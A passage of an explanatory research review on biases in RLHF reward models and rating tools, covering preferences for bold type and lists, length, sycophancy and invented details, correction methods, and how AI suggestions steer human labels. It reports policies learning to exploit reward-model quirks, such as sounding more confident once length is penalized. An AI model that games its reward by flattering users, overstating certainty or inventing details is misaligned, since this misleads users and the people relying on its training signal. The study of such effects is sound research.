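| Links | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| Affirmative tone | 7.3% | 6.5% | 10.1% | 9.1% |

Both people and GPT-4 also favoured bold type and lists. Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's preferences were usually stronger, although the two datasets contain different responses. For exclamation marks, the gap was wider among people.

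To isolate the effect of each pattern, the researchers removed it from responses that contained it, producing 200 pairs per pattern that otherwise matched. A judge unaffected by formatting would pick each version half the time. GPT-4 Turbo picked the version with bold type 89.5% of the time and the version with a list 76% of the time. For FsfairX, an open reward model trained on a mixture of public preference data, the figures were 95.5% for bold type and 68.5% for lists, but only 15% for emojis.

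They then tested how many biased labels it takes to create such a preference. They started from UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4, and deleted every pair that contained the pattern. They added back a few pairs of otherwise matching responses in which only the preferred response had the pattern.

| Added pairs, as a share of the dataset | Bold version wins | List version wins |
|---|---|---|
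| none | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The base dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.14% is about a hundred pairs or fewer. That is enough because the two responses in each added pair differ only in the pattern, so the reward model can predict the label only by rewarding the pattern. The rest of the data doesn't offset this effect, since the researchers had deleted all other examples of the pattern. A hundred biased pairs would probably have less effect in an ordinary dataset, which contains both preferred and rejected responses with lists. Still, the result shows why a small systematic bias can matter more than the random label flips in Wu's experiment, which barely changed accuracy.

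Developers can use a reward model without further training by sampling n responses and keeping the one it scores highest, a method called best-of-n. Zhang and colleagues did this with a reward model biased towards bold type and lists. As n grew, the share of selected responses with bold type rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. Both shares also rose with the reward model trained on the filtered data alone.

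Training the policy had a larger effect. The next experiment started from a chat model that rarely used bold type and trained it in three ways with reward models biased towards bold type and lists.

| Training | Responses with bold type | Responses with lists | Win rate on AlpacaEval, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| DPO in one round | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
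| DPO in three rounds, each with new responses | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |

One round of DPO trains only on responses from the original model, which rarely used bold type. With repeated rounds or PPO, the model produces new responses as it changes, so the reward model has more and more bold type to reward. The win rates suggest that the responses also got better, but AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 as its judge, and GPT-4 is also biased toward bold type and lists, so some of the gain may come from formatting.

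### Why a mild preference can become a habit

The arithmetic of policy training explains the growth. Developers usually maximise the score minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. If a list adds b points to a response's score and changes nothing else, the policy that best satisfies this goal has

odds of a list after training = odds before × exp(b / c)

where c is the weight on the penalty. Take a model that writes lists 27% of the time and the bonus of 0.64 points from the Skywork data. With c at 1, the share of lists rises to 41%. With c at 0.1, the value that Zhang and colleagues used for DPO, it rises above 99%. Real training stops well short of this optimum, and not every prompt leaves room for a list. But labels that favour structure about two times in three can, in principle, produce a model that almost always uses it.

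The same formula explains why a policy may never pick up some of the reward model's oddities. At c = 0.1, a bonus of 0.41 multiplies the odds of triple spacing by 60, but those odds start so close to zero that triple spacing remains rare. Wang and colleagues make this point about their own findings, and add that it is hard to predict which oddities will appear during training.

### What audits of newer reward models found

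To compare reward models directly with people, Bharadwaj and colleagues built pairs of responses that differed mainly in length, structure, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. GPT-4o rewrote each original response to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both versions had been rewritten. Three people judged each of the 100 pairs per feature. The researchers compared the majority verdicts with those of four reward models trained on the Skywork dataset.

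The reward models' rankings differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs. Some of that is noise, since three people are not a reliable guide on a close pair, but the rate varied a good deal by feature. It exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness and was lowest for structure, at roughly 15%. The models scored the structured version higher 89.5% of the time, and people preferred it about as often. The reward models had therefore learned people's preference for lists fairly accurately, but had wrongly learned to favor technical language and broad, unspecific claims.

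On average across the five features, people were slightly less likely to choose the response with more of the feature (correlation −0.12), while a strong reward model tended to choose it (+0.36).

Later Skywork models do much better on RM-Bench, a benchmark designed to separate style from substance. It pairs a correct response with an incorrect one and varies which has more detail and formatting. The percentage scores below come from *Patterning in Practice* (2026).

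| Reward model | Correct response has the richer style | Same style | Incorrect response has the richer style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older Skywork model, 27 billion parameters | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 0.6 billion | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion (Llama 3.1) | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| The same, trained on 40 million pairs | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |

When the wrong answer looked better, the older reward model chose correctly less than half the time, while the best new one did so more than nine times in ten. The smallest new model's accuracy still fell 35 points between the easiest and hardest conditions, perhaps because it often can't detect which answer is correct and so scores the answers on style.

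However, a model can stop favouring a feature and start penalising it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a short correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length, and a padded correct answer almost three times as long. An older model was far more likely to prefer the correct answer to the wrong one when the correct answer was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data against wordiness, were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was padded.

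They found other problems in all five models:

- When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but", accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.
- When a user suggested a wrong answer, the models sided with the user in 24% to 63% of cases, counting only questions they could otherwise answer correctly.
- Scores were weakly related to how much a response resembled the writing of particular language models. The average correlation was about 0.1, and some individual ones reached 0.2 to 0.4.

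The preference for confident answers matches the Anthropic labels that Movva and colleagues analysed, in which expressing uncertainty went with fewer wins.

Wang and colleagues also tested seven ordinary kinds of formatting. On a broad mix of prompts, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model favoured only bold type. On requests for how-to guides it strongly favoured lists as well, which is reasonable, since a list suits a set of steps. Its response to questions about events that never happened is more worrying. Adding specific invented details raised the score by 2.52 points, which corresponds to a 93% predicted chance of winning, though the AI judge preferred those versions only 16% of the time. The search produced 17 candidate biases, of which 10 held up on new prompts.

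A reward model can score well on a benchmark and still reward such features. *RewardBench 2* is harder than its predecessor, with new human-written prompts and more than two responses to choose from. But it measures whether the reward model picks the correct response, and if few responses contain triple spaces, a model that gives a bonus for them can still pick correctly nearly every time.

### Did human displays cause these preferences?

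Zhang and colleagues showed that biased labels can produce a biased reward model, which in turn produces a biased policy, but not that the biased labels came from what people saw on a screen. In their main dataset, GPT-4 produced the labels. A reward model trained on the unfiltered version picked responses with bold type 89% of the time and those with lists 92.5% of the time. Deleting all pairs with either format brought both figures close to 50%. So the reward model learned the preference from the labels, or at least from those pairs, even though no person had looked at a rendered page to produce the labels. GPT-4 may have acquired this preference from human raters earlier, but we can't tell from this experiment.

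The leading open reward models are even further removed from the displays that human raters see. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) labelled their data in two stages. The first covered about a million pairs. People carefully labelled some of them, and the researchers used these labels to check the reward model and as examples for AI models, which labelled the training data. In the second stage, AI models and earlier reward models filtered and labelled tens of millions more pairs without human help. The final training set had 26 million pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the labels in the Skywork dataset they analysed as human, but even that dataset includes pairs that other researchers had built to correct the biases of AI judges.

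A reward model can also inherit tendencies from the language model it is built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from two base models, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, with identical data and settings. They then had the reward models score every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models ranked words about achievement and freedom higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about love and relationships higher. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. It took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to largely remove the gap, and reward models built on a third base model, Qwen, still differed from both after that many.

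These results are about values, but one detail suggests that formatting may work the same way. When Christian and colleagues directly compared the chat versions of the two base models on that question, the pair of asterisks that opens bold type in Markdown distinguished Gemma's answers from Llama's more than any word did. A reward model built on Gemma could therefore score bold type higher than one built on Llama, even before it is trained on any labels. Nobody appears to have tested this.

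To measure the display's effect, researchers would have to vary only the display. They could show the same pairs of responses to two randomly assigned groups, one with Markdown rendered and one with the raw text, then train a reward model on each group's labels, using the same base model and settings. Edited pairs like those of Zhang and colleagues would show how much each reward model favours bold type or lists. If only the model trained on the rendered group's labels favours them, the preference came from the display. If both models favour them equally, the preference came from the base model or from something raters could see on either screen, such as better content in responses with lists. A third reward model, trained on shuffled labels, would help separate those two explanations. Each version would need several training runs, since the difference could be small.

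### What corrections gain and what they remove

Developers who want a reward model to ignore formatting could delete the pairs that contain it, but Zhang and colleagues lost 57% of their data this way. They compared deletion with a reward model that has two outputs, one for quality and one for format. The model is trained so that the sum of the two scores predicts the label. A training penalty also pushes the format score to follow the number of bold words or list items, and the quality score to be unrelated to that number. After training, developers discard the format score.

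| Measure | No correction | Deleting pairs | Separate format score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold version wins | 89.0% | 49.0% | 50.5% |
| List version wins | 92.5% | 52.5% | 53.0% |
| RewardBench accuracy, chat | 98.3% | 92.2% | 97.2% |
| RewardBench accuracy, hard chat | 71.4% | 64.4% | 72.8% |
| RewardBench accuracy, safety | 83.1% | 75.5% | 82.9% |
| RewardBench accuracy, reasoning | 85.1% | 81.4% | 89.7% |

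The separate score removed nearly all of the preference with almost no loss of accuracy. It first needed an adjustment, because bold type is so rare that many batches of training data contained none, which made the extra penalty unstable. But before measuring accuracy, the researchers removed the test pairs in which only one response had the format, so the test can't show whether the correction also removed formatting that people found useful.

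Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models to penalize unwanted features by adding pairs in which the rejected response exaggerated the feature, then compared the corrected models with people. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The original models already favored structure about as much as people did, so training them to penalize it moved them away from human judgment. Average scores on RewardBench hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed both the gains and the losses in agreement with people.

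Another option is to leave the reward model unchanged and subtract points for length while training the policy. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a small Llama model and the 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, running each setting four times.

| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
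| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed the same. Training without the length penalty changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the rise in confidence and the drop in trivia accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues explain this as a shift in what the policy exploits. When longer responses are penalized, the policy can gain more by sounding certain, because reward models score certainty higher and it takes fewer words than hedging. That fits the greater confidence, but the drop in accuracy may also have a simpler cause. The shorter responses may have left out reasoning that had helped the model reach the answer.

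They also prove that developers cannot detect such a shift by testing the corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses, even if they know the true quality of every response. The proof describes four starting models for which all such tests give identical results. Training succeeds without side effects with the first, succeeds but increases another unwanted feature with the second, swaps one bias for another with the third, and overcorrects with the fourth. These differences don't show up in the tests because training produces responses outside the fixed set.

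*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) corrects for length by estimating the average score of responses at each length and subtracting it, and reports consistently better results on AlpacaEval. When Lamparth and colleagues retested the method on five reward models, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 across all prompts together. But best-of-n compares responses to the same prompt, and in those comparisons on AlpacaEval, the four strongest reward models now scored shorter responses higher. For three of them, the relationship with length was stronger than before the correction. On mathematics problems, all five scored longer responses higher, and one lost 3.6 points of accuracy. A correction that fits all prompts on average can be wrong for each prompt, because some prompts need longer answers than others.

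Fein and colleagues edit the reward models' internal representations instead. They average a model's activations on padded answers and on short ones, treat the difference as the direction that represents length, and remove that component before the model computes a score. When the models chose among responses to the same mathematics problem, the average correlation between score and length fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. The average score on *RewardBench 2* fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. A similar edit made the models penalize expressions of uncertainty less. The method failed for sycophancy because removing the preference for agreeing with users who were wrong also removed the preference for agreeing with users who were right.

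Newer methods look for the unwanted features automatically. *BiasReducer* (2026) learns which attributes a reward model responds to and adjusts only the model's final layer. Its average gains on three benchmarks were 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates explanations of a reward model's scores, tests them on edited responses, and retrains the model using the explanations that the tests support. From 50 pairs, it identified six suspect preferences in one model, including redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. Both report gains on fixed benchmarks, but by the proof above, such gains cannot show how a policy trained on the corrected scores would behave.

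Of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed, 17 included some evidence about response quality after selection or training, and in five of those, quality fell in at least one setting. None reported enough to show that the correction hadn't just moved the problem to another feature. Lamparth and colleagues recommend trying a corrected reward model with at least two starting models and reporting length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness. For a feature like lists, developers would also need new human comparisons of the resulting responses, because measuring correctness alone doesn't reveal whether readers miss the formatting.

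## Can better rating tools bring labels closer to outcomes?

Developers can correct a reward model after raters have given their labels, but they can also change what raters see beforehand, as OpenAI did when it added white lines so that people could judge a robot's grasp. Most such tools give raters information that already exists, such as whether a program runs, whereas the hindsight experiments simulated a future outcome.

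### Running the code before the vote

*BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) extends the design of Chatbot Arena so that voters can run the code they are comparing. A voter types a request and two anonymous models answer. The site extracts the code from each answer, installs the packages it needs and runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do little damage. The voter then sees two web pages, games or charts side by side and can click through them, type into them, or edit the code and run it again. The site holds back both results until the slower one is ready, which stops voters from rewarding speed. Scale AI's ranking had to correct for loading time afterwards.

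In one example, two models each wrote a web photo gallery. Both programs looked reasonable as text, but only one produced a working, attractive grid of pictures.

Over five months the site collected about 14,000 conversations. The researchers kept 4,731 votes from conversations that had at least two turns and in which the code had run. They had no comparison group that voted after only reading the code, so nobody knows how many votes changed because people could run it. The nearest evidence comes from 15 AI models that the researchers asked to predict the human votes, first from the code alone and then with the results of running it, such as error logs and screenshots. The table shows the percentage of votes that each of six models predicted correctly, choosing between A, B and a tie.

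| AI judge | Code only | Code and results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6 | 63.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53.9 | 62.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7 | 66.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7 | 62.3 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 44.2 | 46.2 |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3 | 46.8 |

Thirteen of the 15 AI judges did better when they saw the results of running the code. The simplest explanation is that the human votes depended partly on what people saw when the code ran. It is less likely that people could have reached the same verdicts from the code alone while the AI judges could not, because few people can picture a web page from a few hundred lines of code. The gains were largest for the most visual results. On diagrams, Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 55.0% to 71.8%. The two judges that did worse were both InternVL3 models, so the extra evidence can also confuse some judges.

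Two experienced programmers later ran the code from 470 of the comparisons and voted again. One agreed with the original votes 80.4% of the time and the other 86.0%, and they agreed with each other 83.2% of the time. Ordinary voters therefore did about as well as experts, but both groups used the same display, so this check can't detect mistakes that the display encourages in everyone.

Such mistakes seem likely because most people test very little. Of 5,557 recorded sessions in which users interacted with a running program, 72% lasted 30 seconds or less. That is long enough to see whether a page loads and looks right, but not to discover that it loses data when two people use it at once. The evaluators in the programming study by Wen and colleagues had much longer, but they still relied on a few simple tests and missed many errors. Training a model on votes from a tool like this would still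 reward programs that impress users in the first 30 seconds.

People also don't always run code when they can. *Prompt Programming* (2025) describes a teaching platform on which students could choose whether to run the code a model had written for them. They ran it about 65–70% of the time, and more often when it was correct. Perhaps they could see that some programs were wrong without running them. Adding a "run" button to a rating tool therefore does not guarantee that raters will run the code before labeling it. Zhuo and colleagues dealt with this by leaving out conversations in which no code ran.

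Votes look somewhat different when raters don't have to run the code. *SWE-IF* (2025) compares Arena's ratings of models, based on more than 800,000 coding votes, with two automatic scores, one for whether a model's code works and one for whether it follows the instructions. A mixture of the two scores matched the ratings best, but the instruction-following score alone had a rank correlation with the ratings more than 0.1 higher than the working-code score alone. Voters may have judged what they could check by reading, or they may care a great deal about getting what they asked for. BigCodeArena's ranking has a correlation of 0.68 with Chatbot Arena's ranking for coding questions. Running the code may explain some of the difference, but the two sites also have different users and questions.

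Most of the burden falls on the developer, who has to maintain a sandbox for each kind of program. BigCodeArena supports ten languages and eight environments, and it doesn't run code for requests outside them.

### Looking things up

Raters can check factual claims by searching, much as they can check code by running it. Liu and colleagues at Skywork required the annotators who labelled pairs for its second-generation reward models to check factual claims with a search engine and to have an AI model run any code whose correctness was in doubt. Annotators could also consult AI assistants, but had to make the final judgment themselves. Beside each pair, they saw AI-written notes that gave the type of task, how objective and how contested the preference was, what a good response would have, and a guideline for that comparison.

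The team also tested how much these aids mattered by having the same annotators label three similar sets of pairs, with different help for each set, and training a reward model on each.

| What annotators had | Reward model's average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| (starting model, no new labels) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 |
| The same, plus AI-written notes | 72.1 |
| The full procedure, with search and AI assistants | 74.2 |

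Before this test, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the first gain could be noise, and the second is not much larger. The third is too large to explain that way. Several of the benchmarks use questions with checkable answers, so the improvement isn't just a matter of taste. This is probably the most direct evidence that giving raters more help in judging responses produces a better reward model. But it comes from one round of one team's project, and because the full procedure combined search, AI assistants and strict rules, the result doesn't show which of them helped.

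The researchers also relabelled their human-verified pairs using four methods and measured how often each method agreed with the original labels. These figures are easier to misread than the project's first set.

| Method | Objective preferences | Subjective preferences |
|---|---|---|
| AI models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
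| The same, with similar labelled pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

These scores measure agreement with the original labels, not with outcomes. People made those labels with the search engine, the AI assistants and the AI-written guidelines, so a method that uses the same aids will tend to agree with them, including their mistakes. The examples in the last row came from the same collection of labels, so the highest-scoring method had access to the original annotators' decisions on similar cases.

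Agreement was six points higher on objective preferences and one point higher on subjective ones with AI models and human curation than with people working without AI tools. That would make sense if the models mainly supplied facts. Adding the examples raised agreement by another six points on objective preferences and seven on subjective ones. Since subjective preferences involve fewer facts, the examples may have helped mostly by showing how this team of annotators tended to decide.

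Labeling each pair took an annotator between ten seconds and five minutes and cost between $0.10 and $0.70. Fewer than 20 people produced about 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, and the work lasted about nine months. Annotators discarded pairs when they couldn't decide which option they preferred, so the data contains fewer close comparisons than ordinary use would produce.

### Splitting responses into claims

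Even a rater who has all the facts must find the differences between two long responses. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *DxHF*, built an interface that helps raters find them. GPT-4 splits each sentence into claims that each contain one piece of information. For example, it splits a sentence about an actor's career into four claims, including "He has written two short films" and "He has directed two short films". A second model estimates how relevant each claim is to the user's question, and the interface shows less relevant claims in paler grey. It also draws lines between similar claims in the two responses and labels each line with a keyword. The full responses stay on the screen, and raters can hide the claims.

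In the study, 160 people each judged five pairs with DxHF and five on an ordinary screen. Their choices matched the reference labels 66.3% of the time with DxHF, compared with 61.6% on the ordinary screen (p = 0.029). They took an average of 18 seconds longer per pair with DxHF. When the researchers left out answers given with the highest confidence, the gain in matches was 6.4 percentage points.

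But Bai and colleagues had collected the reference labels at Anthropic from raters using an ordinary screen. DxHF therefore brought people closer to the choices of earlier raters, and nobody checked whether it brought them closer to the facts. Those earlier raters often preferred links that led nowhere, so a tool that helped people notice dead links could score worse on this measure. The experiment also used only ten pairs, none of which needed specialist knowledge, so the result may not hold for other pairs.

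In a smaller test with 36 people, participants matched the reference labels 66.7% of the time with the full version, 65.7% without the connecting lines, and about 63% without the shading. These differences could easily be due to chance. Participants did rate the full version as more useful.

Splitting a text into claims also changes what raters weigh. Shi and colleagues say that their design does not suit judgments about tone, style or coherence, and one participant warned that analysing claims can mislead people who haven't read the whole text. An argument whose steps are all true but whose conclusion doesn't follow would look sound as a list of claims. The design might also reduce the influence of formatting, because the claims appear without headings or bold type, but the experiment did not test this, and the formatted originals remain visible beside the claims.

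*Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes a process that ends with an ordinary choice between the two responses. If a developer keeps only that choice, the training data won't include the claims it was based on.

### Marking the passages that matter

CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, record more of the rater's judgment. Their annotators read a question, a source document and two responses from a small Llama model. They highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons from a list, and then chose the better response. They marked an average of 4.7 disliked passages and 0.5 liked passages per response.

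The researchers then had the same Llama model rewrite the disliked passages one at a time, in order. Each version forms a training pair with the next one, and the later version counts as preferred. A response with three disliked passages yields three pairs, and the two versions in each pair differ mainly in the passage that the annotator criticised. Because the rest of the text barely changes, a reward model or a policy is less likely to learn a preference for something irrelevant, such as length.

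Highlighting added little time, with annotators taking 455 seconds for a pair with highlights and 419 seconds for a simple choice, presumably because they spent most of that time reading. To compare the methods, the researchers trained models on different kinds of pairs and had four people judge the results on 40 new prompts. The ratings use the Elo scale from chess.

| Training pairs | Elo rating |
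|---|---|
| None | 1383 |
| Ordinary choices between two responses | 1465 |
| Original and a version with the first disliked passage rewritten | 1525 |
| Original and fully rewritten version | 1612 |
| Each version and the next | 1634 |

The 169-point gap between ordinary choices and the last method means that the last method's model would win about 73% of comparisons between the two. With only 263 comparisons in total, the 95% interval is wide, from about 51% to 81%. The last method also had 1,303 training pairs, while the others had 277. This explains little of its lead, because a version trained on fewer pairs still reached 1620.

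But nobody compared each rewritten passage with the original. CH-Wang and colleagues labelled each pair on the assumption that the model had fixed what the annotator disliked, much as Bai and colleagues assumed that edited responses had improved. They acknowledge that some intermediate versions may be worse, for example because half the text has a new style and half the old one. Annotators also hardly ever marked exactly the same passages. The researchers interpret this as people noticing different flaws rather than disagreeing about them, which is plausible but untested.

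Highlights show more precisely which problems an annotator noticed, but they don't help the annotator notice more, and this is the more important limit on how close they can bring labels to outcomes. If a false statement sounds right to the annotator, it gets no highlight, and nothing prompts the model to rewrite it.

### Help that steers the label

Most of these designs use an AI model to prepare what raters see. In DxHF, shading highlights the claims that matter. Skywork's annotators saw an AI-written guideline for each pair. To save time, the team also had AI models mark many responses as correct or incorrect before the annotators read them. Such help becomes part of the display, and raters may follow it instead of using it to check their own judgment.

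Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how strong this effect can be. They recruited 410 people to label quotes from recorded community conversations, mostly about health and vaccination in New York. Annotators could apply several of 20 themes, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family and friends, to the same quote. A control group worked without help. Three other groups saw GPT-4's labels, either as a list of suggested tags, as a list described as coming from AI, or as options already highlighted on the form. Five people labelled each quote.

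Without suggestions, a majority of annotators agreed with 40% of GPT-4's labels. With suggestions, a majority agreed with between 81% and 87%, depending on the format. All five annotators agreed with 8% of GPT-4's labels in the control group and with 38% when the form already had them highlighted. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI did not make them much more independent.

The suggestions didn't save time. Annotators spent 54 seconds on a quote without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although part of the increase came from an extra question about how useful the suggestions were. With suggestions, annotators also felt more confident and passed simple checks of their understanding at about the same rate, so a developer who looked only at these two measures would have noticed nothing wrong.

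Some of the added labels may have been improvements. A person reading a quote can easily overlook one of 20 themes, and a suggestion may be a useful reminder. The study has no expert labels to check this against. But the changes were large enough to alter conclusions. In the control group, "basing decisions on data" was the rarest of the personal motives for vaccination, applied to four quotes out of 200. Raters who saw a list of suggestions applied it to 19.

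The effect is especially damaging when developers test an AI against labels it helped produce. GPT-4's F1 score, a common measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Tests of a reward model have the same problem if the labels come from people who saw a similar model's assessments.

These annotators labelled themes, a task that Schroeder and colleagues chose because it has many defensible answers. If people were comparing responses instead, suggestions would probably matter most on close pairs.

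### Judging first and seeing help afterwards

One remedy is to withhold AI help until raters have submitted their own answers. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) used this procedure to collect judgments about AI agents that write messages on someone's behalf and may reveal private details. The rater reads a short story, the user's instruction and two possible messages. For each message, the rater marks whether it leaks sensitive information and whether it omits something the task needs, then picks the better one and writes an explanation. After submitting these answers, the rater sees an AI-written comparison and can change any of the answers.

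The comparison lists the pieces of information in each message and shows which appear in only one. It does not indicate whether a detail is private or relevant. It therefore gives raters less guidance than a suggested label would, though the AI still determines what counts as a piece of information.

The dataset has 3,516 annotations of 1,350 message pairs from 599 people. Two raters agreed on the preferred message 78.1% of the time, or 0.61 after correcting for chance. Both figures are based on the raters' answers after any changes, so they don't measure what the comparison contributed. The pairs were also easier than average, because the researchers kept only those for which at least two of three AI judges agreed on a winner.

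Agreement on omissions was only 0.12 by the same corrected measure, partly because raters marked few omissions. Tamber and colleagues also point out that raters did not see the emails, calendar entries and stored memories that the agent had used. A rater could notice that one message left out a meeting time if the other message included it. If both left it out, the rater could not detect the gap, even with the AI comparison. Changing whether raters judge before or after getting help does not supply the missing information.

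A tool that works this way produces two labels for each pair, and the developer has to choose between them. The first is free of the AI's influence but may contain oversights. When giving the second, the rater may have corrected an oversight or simply followed the AI. People might also stick to their first answer, as raters usually did in the study of translation tools. Storing both answers would at least let the developer see how often people change their minds and in which direction. Testing whether the changes are improvements requires pairs with a known answer.

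*Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how the social media platform RedNote uses two groups of annotators to check the AI judges that score answers from its search engine. One group sees only the question and the answer, while the other also sees the AI judge's reasoning and the evidence it cites, which can help them catch a plausible falsehood. Senior experts decide when the two groups disagree.

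The first group can't absorb the AI's opinion because its members never see it. But two groups have to score the answers, and experts have to resolve the conflicts. When RedNote deployed the resulting search model, the rate at which users searched again fell by 2.81%. This rate is closer to an outcome than most measures in this field, but the drop reflects the entire training method, and the two groups were a small part of that.

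### Keeping a record of the display

With any of these tools, a later analyst can measure the effect of the display only if someone recorded what the display was. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual record as containing only a prompt, two responses and a label. Skywork's collection combines pairs from more than 40 public sources in a similar form. Its added notes describe the task and the preference, but not the screen on which a rater may have seen the pair.

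A fuller record would answer questions that the standard one leaves open.

| What to store with each label | What an analyst could then test |
|---|---|
| The version of the tool, and whether it rendered the formatting | whether people favour lists only when they see them as lists |
| Any cuts, separately for the rater and the reward model | whether the passage that decided the choice reached the reward model |
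| The exact question and the position of each response | whether new wording or a change of sides shifts the labels |
| Time spent, links opened and code run | whether people who checked chose differently from those who didn't |
| Any AI help, and the answer given before it appeared | how often the help changed the label |

No developer appears to publish the display, the cuts, the question and the time together for each preference label. Of the projects described here, BigCodeArena comes closest. Zhuo and colleagues log the user's messages, the sandbox, the results of running the code, and a timed sequence of clicks, scrolling, typing and window resizing. They record positions relative to the screen so that someone could replay what a user did. Several other projects record time. CH-Wang and colleagues used it to compare how long two kinds of feedback took, and Tamber and colleagues used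 it to remove people who rushed.

Most of this takes little storage. A developer can record a version number instead of saving thousands of identical screens, as long as they keep a working copy of each version. Detailed logs of what people type are more sensitive. Zhuo and colleagues warn that they can't guarantee that they have removed all personal information from the messages they collect.

A fuller record would also make quality checks easier to interpret. Liu, Wang and colleagues propose monitoring how consistent annotators are with themselves instead of how often they agree with an expert, because two careful people can legitimately prefer different responses. But if the screen changed between two judgments of the same pair, an annotator may have changed their answer more because of the screen than because of carelessness.

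Logs alone show only correlations, so a developer also has to assign versions to raters at random and record the assignments to isolate the tool's effect. Suppose a developer wants to know whether rendering changes how often raters choose a response with a list over one without. If the labels are independent, the developer would need roughly 9,800 such comparisons per version for an 80% chance of detecting a two-percentage-point shift, or about 1,600 for a five-point shift. The larger test would take about two months at the pace of Skywork's annotators.
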